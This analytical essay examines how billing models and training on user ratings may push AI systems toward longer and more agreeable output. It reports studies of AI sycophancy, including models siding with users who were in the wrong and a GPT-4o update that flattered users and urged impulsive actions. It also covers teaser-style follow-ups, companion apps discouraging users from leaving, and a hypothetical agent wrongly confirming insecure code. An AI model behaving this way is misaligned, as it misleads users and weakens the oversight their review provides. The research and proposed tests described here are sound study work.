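There is some evidence that some resellers overcharge. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined bills for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from ten third-party services that resell access to models. Eight charged their published prices, one overcharged by 7.6% and one by 62.8%. The researchers calculated these overcharges from the services' own token counts, so the two services' bills were too high even if the counts were right.

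One of the eight services with a consistent bill reported about 365,000 output tokens, compared with about 201,000 when the researchers used OpenAI directly. Longer answers, a different model or a false count could each explain the difference. None of these bills shows that a leading developer misreports tokens.

### When longer answers pay

Under honest billing, the gain from length depends on how the customer pays. If a customer requests a answers a month with n tokens each, a provider that charges by the token makes a profit of

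a × n × (r − c)

With a flat monthly fee F, the profit is

F − a × n × c

The table compares per-token pricing with a $20 subscription for a customer who requests 1,000 answers a month. As before, the price is $40 per million tokens and the cost is $20. The table assumes that 300 words take 400 tokens, and it leaves out the charge for the customer's questions.

| Each month | 300-word answers | 900-word answers |
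|---|---|---|
| Tokens generated | 400,000 | 1,200,000 |
| Cost to the provider | $8 | $24 |
| Profit if the customer pays by the token | $8 | $24 |
| Profit if the customer pays a flat $20 | $12 | −$4 |

When answers become three times as long, the provider's profit from the customer who pays by the token triples, as long as that customer asks as many questions as before. If longer answers led the customer to ask fewer than a third as many, the provider would earn less than before. If the price per token were below the cost of generating it, every extra token would add to the provider's losses. For the customer with the subscription, the provider's $12 profit becomes a $4 loss.

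GitHub (2026) said that a quick question and a coding session of several hours could cost a Copilot user the same, and that it had absorbed much of the extra cost of running the longer sessions. It called this unsustainable, temporarily tightened usage limits and stopped businesses from signing up online. Since June 2026, the $10 monthly plan has included $10 of credits, which customers spend according to the number of tokens they use. They can buy more when the credits run out.

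After the change, some customers reported using up a month's allowance in less than a day, according to Ars Technica's *AI costs how much?* (2026). Complaints on social media don't show how common this was, but they suggest that demand may fall if token bills rise sharply.

Many companies sell the same model both by subscription and by the token. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, subscribers could use it from $20 a month, while developers paid by the token. If Anthropic trained the model to be wordy, it would earn more from developers and spend more on serving subscribers. But subscriptions have usage limits, so longer answers can also exhaust a subscriber's allowance sooner and push them towards a more expensive plan.

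### Competition and scarce computing power

Competition limits what a provider can gain from padding. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million input tokens (the text the model reads) and $40 per million output tokens, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra. But prices can also rise. Willison (2026), who tracks them on his blog, noted that Google had scheduled the price of two Gemini 4 models to double on 1 December 2026, to $4 and $20.

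Willison argues that comparing prices per token no longer makes much sense, because models can use very different numbers of tokens for the same task. Buyers can compare the cost of a whole task instead. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut one of its input prices by 75%.

A model that uses fewer tokens can therefore win customers. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1 on coding at about 60% of the cost per task, mainly because it used fewer tokens than any other agent in the comparison. Google likewise advertises Gemini 4 Argon as using fewer tokens per turn than Gemini 4 Carbon, which has the same price per token. Buyers who measure costs are more likely to be swayed by such savings than those who see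 only a monthly total and don't know how many tokens the work needed.

A shortage of computing power also weakens a provider's incentive to pad answers. If its processors are already busy, each token of padding displaces one that another customer would have paid for. The provider then earns as much from three short answers to three customers as from one answer three times as long, and it satisfies more customers.

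OpenAI's prices suggest that its computing power is worth more at some times than others. It charges 40% less for eligible requests that can wait up to eight hours, and three times the standard rate for its fastest service with GPT-6.2 Astra. A provider has more to gain from longer output when it has idle processors, because the extra tokens don't displace other customers' requests.

### Why models write at length

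Models can become wordy even if their developers have no plan to raise customers' bills. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict those choices, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

If raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time, perhaps because it looks more thorough, a reward model trained on their choices will learn to score longer answers higher. A chatbot trained with that reward model will then learn to write more. Developers can reduce this bias by collecting more comparisons between answers of similar length, or by estimating how much length alone affects the choices and subtracting that from the score. In 2024, Chatbot Arena, a website where the public votes between models' answers, introduced rankings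 that adjust for length and formatting in a similar way.

Training for reasoning can also lengthen output. Developers give a model problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and reward correct answers. Working through more steps often helps, so the model may learn to reason at greater length. If the reward depends only on the final answer, useless steps do not reduce it. Developers can penalize length, but too large a penalty may also discourage useful reasoning.

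Users can often choose how much reasoning they want. OpenAI explains to its business customers that more reasoning effort doesn't change the price per token but can raise the total cost. Willison asked three Gemini 4 models to write the code for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, and recorded these numbers of output tokens:

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
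| Gemini 4 Carbon | 9,153 | 11,020 | 20,305 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 10,177 | 11,090 | 17,158 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 2,996 | 3,964 | 5,311 |

Carbon used more than twice as many tokens at high effort as at low effort. Argon, which Google advertises as the more economical of the two, used fewer tokens than Carbon only at high effort. Hydrogen used the fewest tokens but drew the plainest pelicans. The drawings differed in quality, and a single drawing is not enough to rank the models.

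Larger tests also show wide differences in output length. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (Max)* reports that the model generated 54.3 million tokens on a standard set of tasks, compared with a median of 72.6 million for similar models. Artificial Analysis lists 110 million for a version of Claude Fable 5.1, although that version may have taken a different edition of the test. The developers of both models have since released newer ones.

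These totals include reasoning, so they are a poor measure of how much a person has to read. In Artificial Analysis's test of Gemini 4 Argon, the reasoning cost $815 and the rest of the output cost $313, according to figures that Willison reproduces. If both had the same price per token, about 72% of the generated tokens were reasoning. A model could use many tokens on reasoning that a reviewer might never see and still give a short answer.

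Code length has to be measured separately. Reviewers at the company that ordered a doubling of output received larger pull requests, but that does not show whether the models used more lines than each task needed. Researchers could test this by giving several models the same tasks and comparing the length of the solutions that pass the same checks.

### Testing for hidden lengthening

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, looked for services that secretly lengthen answers. They first tested the practice on four models that they ran themselves, where hidden instructions, changes to the customer's question and extra training each made the average answer more than ten times as long. Accuracy fell by an average of 1.88 percentage points, so a customer who checked only whether the answers were right would probably not notice.

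All these methods work by making the model less likely to stop. After each token, the model assigns some probability to ending the answer. If that probability were always 0.25%, the average answer would be 1/0.0025, or 400, tokens long. Cutting the probability to a third would triple the average length. Real probabilities change from one token to the next, but Chen and colleagues found the same general pattern. The first intervention made the model much less likely to stop, and further ones had little additional effect.

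One proposed test is meant to help customers detect whether a service is lengthening its answers. The customer sends each question twice, once as it is and once with a request that should make the answer longer. A normal service should give a much longer answer the second time. If the service has already lengthened its answers, the request should add much less.

Chen and colleagues tried this on 15 third-party services that offered OpenAI models, asking each 20 questions, and flagged seven of them. The average false alarm rate in their earlier tests was below 2%. At that rate, less than one false alarm would be expected among 15 services, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the seven flags.

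The models themselves may be a better explanation. The test flagged none of the four services that advertised GPT-4o-mini, but seven of the ten that advertised versions of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6. Newer models may respond less to a request for length, in which case a test developed on other models could flag normal behaviour as manipulation. Six of the seven flagged services also had a score exactly at the threshold. Running the same test on OpenAI's own service would help distinguish these explanations.

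Chen and colleagues say that their results don't prove deliberate manipulation by any service. They also didn't compare services that charge by the token with services that charge a flat fee, so the study can't show that pricing causes longer answers. Researchers could test this more directly by comparing the length of Copilot's answers to the same questions before and after GitHub's change to token billing in June 2026, with the same model and settings. If Copilot's answers jumped in length but the same model's answers through other companies did not, that would be suspicious, though GitHub might have had a technical reason.

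Strong evidence that a developer deliberately trained a model to be wordy would have to come from inside the company. For example, its records might show that staff knew that an extra reward for length did not improve answers but kept it because it raised revenue. None of the studies described here had access to such records.

### What length costs the reviewer

Suppose a reviewer reads 240 words a minute and has 50 answers to check. Reading them all once takes 62.5 minutes if each answer has 300 words, and just over three hours if each has 900. These times don't include looking up references or testing claims, and most people would need longer for technical material.

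Longer answers add little to the customer's token bill compared with the cost of reading them. At 400 tokens per 300 words and $40 per million tokens, the extra 600 words in each answer add about 3 cents, or $1.60 for all 50 answers. Reading those extra words takes two hours and five minutes. If the reviewer's time costs $60 an hour, that comes to $125, about 78 times the extra token charge.

An organisation that watches only its AI bill could therefore accept wordy answers that cost far more in staff time. Charging by the character instead, or reporting token counts accurately, would not change this. Cheaper tokens could make the problem worse by giving customers even less reason to ask for short answers.

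Some extra length saves reviewers time. Suppose a 300-word answer takes 75 seconds to read, but the reviewer then needs five minutes to find the evidence for its main claim. A 900-word answer that quotes the relevant passages takes 3 minutes and 45 seconds to read, and checking the quotations might take another minute. The longer answer would save the reviewer a minute and a half. Cutting every answer to 300 words would reduce reading time but could increase the total time needed for each review (L in Naito's inequality).

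Complaints about long AI review comments in the survey by Newman and colleagues suggest that the extra words in AI output often don't help reviewers. An organisation could test whether the extra length helps by giving reviewers short and long versions of the same answers, with the same planted errors, and comparing how long they take and how many errors they catch.

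## Commercial pressure toward engaging output

Commercial incentives could make output harder to check by making it more agreeable as well as longer. A reply that a plan looks fine takes very little computation to generate, and the user who wrote the plan may like it better than a list of objections. If users rate such replies highly and developers train on the ratings, models could become more agreeable. Users might then trust them more and check less.

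Good evidence shows that people like agreement, and in at least one case user ratings probably helped make a model too agreeable. The evidence that this leads professional reviewers to check less is much weaker.

### Do people prefer a model that agrees?

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. The researchers ran these tests between March and August 2025 (Cheng and colleagues, 2025 preprint), so the rate for current models could be quite different.

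Three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States then tested the effect on users. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the user's actions as either justified or unjustified.

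The table gives the estimated effect of agreement, in points on scales that run up to 7.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801 people) | Real dispute (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
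| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

In the live chats, participants rated the agreeable model's replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted its ability 8% more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. These differences are moderate, but they appeared after a single conversation.

In the middle experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the supposed AI less, but its agreement did not have a detectably smaller effect on their judgement. Knowing that advice comes from an AI therefore seems to offer little protection against flattery.

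The experiments did not include a neutral version of the model. Participants may have disliked being told they were wrong more than they liked being told they were right, in which case a model that corrected people tactfully might lose few customers. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval, so a neutral version would be hard to write. They also asked people if they would return but did not track who did.

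### Favourable ratings for harmful conversations

Real ratings show a similar preference. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used Claude to classify conversations between Claude and its users. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, replace their moral judgement or lead them to act against their own values. For example, in some conversations Claude confirmed a user's elaborate theory of persecution, and in others it wrote a series of romantic messages for the user, word for word.

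Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

Ratings were lower when users recognised the harm. Conversations with signs that users regretted an action, such as sending a message Claude had drafted, had a thumbs-up rate well below average. The rate stayed above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief. People can't mark down a mistake they haven't noticed, so ratings are least useful for the errors that review is supposed to catch.

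This finding is a correlation. Users chose whether to leave a rating, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more challenging reply. The subject of the conversation doesn't seem to explain the result, since the same pattern appeared across subjects.

They also tested whether a reward model would favour the harmful replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to provoke such replies, generated 32 answers to each and selected the ones a standard reward model scored highest. Selecting more strongly for high scores didn't change the share of disempowering answers much. Training therefore doesn't automatically reflect users' liking for these conversations. But the reward model didn't reliably discourage disempowering answers either, even though developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones.

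### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described a case in which ratings did enter training and the model became more agreeable. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

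OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A simplified example shows how that can happen. Let Q be an answer's quality, U the user's approval and w the weight on approval, so that the reward is

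R = (1 − w) × Q + w × U

Suppose a reply that corrects the user has quality 0.9 and approval 0.5, while one that agrees has quality 0.6 and approval 0.9.

| Weight on approval (w) | Reward for correcting the user | Reward for agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 |

With these invented scores, training favours the correction until the weight on approval passes about 43%, and then favours agreement. A developer could cross that point through several small changes that each looked harmless.

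OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and said that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI published no test of the rating signal alone. The account is good evidence that ratings contributed to the shift, but it can't show how much they contributed.

User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. A small group of users had tried the new model and seemed to like it, while some of OpenAI's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy then and sided with the users. It has since said it will test for sycophancy before a release and treat behaviour problems as grounds to block it.

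The quick withdrawal suggests that obvious flattery can be bad for business. OpenAI acted after a weekend of monitoring that included user feedback. A smaller shift toward flattery might not have attracted enough attention for OpenAI to reverse it.

Competition may have increased the use of such feedback. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, The Wall Street Journal, 2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive declared a "code red" in response to Google's progress. He wanted the company to make better use of "user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, which cites the Journal's reporting.

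The blog ziyunli quotes the Journal's account of how GPT-4o learned from such signals. ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day and recorded which they preferred. Early versions that OpenAI trained heavily on these choices improved little on its internal tests of science and reasoning, but GPT-4o was popular. Engineers kept relying on the signals, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe. The account supports the claim that competition encourages training on what users like, but it doesn't show that OpenAI wanted flattery, which its published rules for model behaviour discourage.

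### Offers to continue and appeals not to leave

A model can also hold a user's attention by giving them a reason to send another message. In March 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce what it called "teaser-style phrasing". TechRound's *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business* lists examples from the release notes, such as "You'll never believe…". Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5.3 Instant Update to Curb ChatGPT's Teaser-Style Follow-Ups* reports that users had complained that these endings were annoying and designed to keep them talking, and that some said they had stopped using ChatGPT.

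In May, OpenAI said GPT-5.5 Instant also avoided unnecessary follow-up questions when people asked for casual advice, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). In *Serious Report*, a later complaint on OpenAI's forum, one user says GPT-5.6 ends many replies with two or three suggested next steps. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how often general assistants add such offers, so people outside the companies can't tell whether the updates worked.

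Counting offers of further help wouldn't show whether they are manipulative. A coding agent that offers to test an untested case may catch a bug the user would have missed, but one that withholds a known problem until the user asks for "one more thing" wastes their time. Researchers could remove the offers for a random half of users and compare how many in each group finish their task and how long they take.

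Companies that make companion products, which people use for friendship or romance, have a more direct reason to discourage users from ending a conversation. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines manipulative messages that companion apps send when a user tries to leave. It treats time spent and enjoyment as separate outcomes, because a person may stay out of guilt, anger or curiosity without enjoying the conversation.

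Attachment to a chatbot can also accompany very long conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued, on average, more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. The message could come from either the user or the chatbot, and a user who already felt attached would probably have stayed longer anyway, so the result doesn't show that romantic replies prolong conversations.

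Trying a companion chatbot doesn't necessarily lead to continued use. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to either a companion chatbot or word games for 21 days. Four weeks later, 65 people in each group completed a survey. In the chatbot group, only 14 had used the chatbot after the study ended, and 6 were still using it. In the other group, 40 had kept playing the word games, and 26 were still playing. But the participants hadn't sought out a companion, so the study provides little evidence about the minority who become attached.

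### Tokens, subscriptions and advertising

Each source of income rewards a different kind of engagement, and none of them directly rewards a user for checking the answer.

| Source of income | What earns the company more | Possible effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Payment by the token | More text for each customer | Longer answers |
| Subscriptions | More renewals and less computing per subscriber | Agreeable but fairly short answers |
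| Advertising | More occasions to show an advertisement | More visits and longer conversations |

Training on user ratings can produce sycophancy under any of these arrangements, and even at a non-profit or a developer with no income, because the cause is users' preferences. Income still matters because it affects how much weight a company gives to popularity.

OpenAI has all three kinds of income. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by the end of August, less than 200 days after its launch, advertising in ChatGPT was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so advertising earned an average of less than $1 a year per user. At the cost of $20 per million tokens assumed earlier, a dollar pays for only about 125 answers of 300 words.

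Many users see no advertisements, so those who do must bring in more advertising revenue than the average user, and the models that serve free users may cost less to run. Even so, one more month from a $20-a-month subscriber brings in as much as a year of advertising to at least 20 average users. OpenAI therefore probably has a stronger reason now to please people so that they renew than to prolong their chats so that they see more advertisements, though that could change as advertising grows.

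OpenAI says that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) adds that the company labels advertisements and has safeguards to help keep them out of emotionally vulnerable conversations. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the system that selects advertisements runs separately from the one that writes replies. This separation makes it harder for an advertiser to affect a particular answer, but it wouldn't stop OpenAI from training the model in ways that bring people back more often, which would also give the company more opportunities to show advertisements.

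OpenAI's advertising rules may not last. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, reports that by August 2026 the company had changed them four times since March, most recently to allow some health and finance advertisements.

There seems to be no published independent test of whether the answers match these statements. An auditor could put the same questions to accounts with and without advertisements, using the same model and settings, and compare how often the model agrees with false claims, how long its answers are and how often it offers to continue. The test would detect differences between the accounts but miss a change OpenAI had trained into the model for everyone.

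### From personal advice to professional review

Flattery should be more limited in discussions of pull requests than in discussions of personal conflicts. Code can fail a test, colleagues can object, and a company that buys an AI tool may care more about defects than about whether its developers feel appreciated. Sharma and colleagues found disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

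That low rate doesn't show that Claude is frank about code. The researchers looked mainly for harm to people's beliefs, values and personal decisions, and an early filter removed purely technical conversations. A reply that wrongly called a function correct might never have reached the main classifier.

Consumer preferences can also reach professional tools through shared models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Instant both in ChatGPT and to developers who build their own products on it. If ratings from personal chats made such a model more agreeable, a company's tool for checking contracts or code could become more agreeable too, even though the company's staff never rated the model's responses.

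In the online shop, the developer might tell the agent that the new address page is secure and ask it to confirm. An agreeable agent says yes and gets a thumbs-up that afternoon. Weeks later, a customer's parcel goes to a stranger and the company discovers the missing ownership check, but nobody changes the rating. A critical agent that found the fault would have delayed the release and might have annoyed the developer. Unless the company links later defects to earlier ratings, training on the ratings could favour the agreeable agent.

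Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar loop for people who approve agents' actions. Tired overseers approve plans that sound fluent, developers treat the approvals as signs of success, and training then favours confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. This loop can form even if no developer wants careless oversight. Mitchell and colleagues argue for the loop but don't measure it. They suggest testing it by tracking whether an agent's style changes as its overseers show more signs of fatigue.

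The closest evidence from professional work concerns satisfaction rather than flattery. Most participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' small study liked an interface that didn't help them reject more wrong answers. AI judges rated most of Gemini Code Assist's comments as useful, although the tool missed most of the known bugs. A company that chose review tools by such ratings could easily buy a pleasant one that misses most faults.

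Cheng and colleagues measured trust rather than checking, and a reviewer who trusts a tool may still read every line because the job requires it. Automation bias makes a decline in checking plausible, but an experiment would have to measure it. Researchers could give professional reviewers the same code with the same planted defects and vary only whether the AI's assessment was agreeable, neutral or critical. They could then record how many defects each group found, how long they spent looking and which version they chose to use the next day. If reviewers chose the version with which they found fewer defects, competition for users would favor tools that weaken review.
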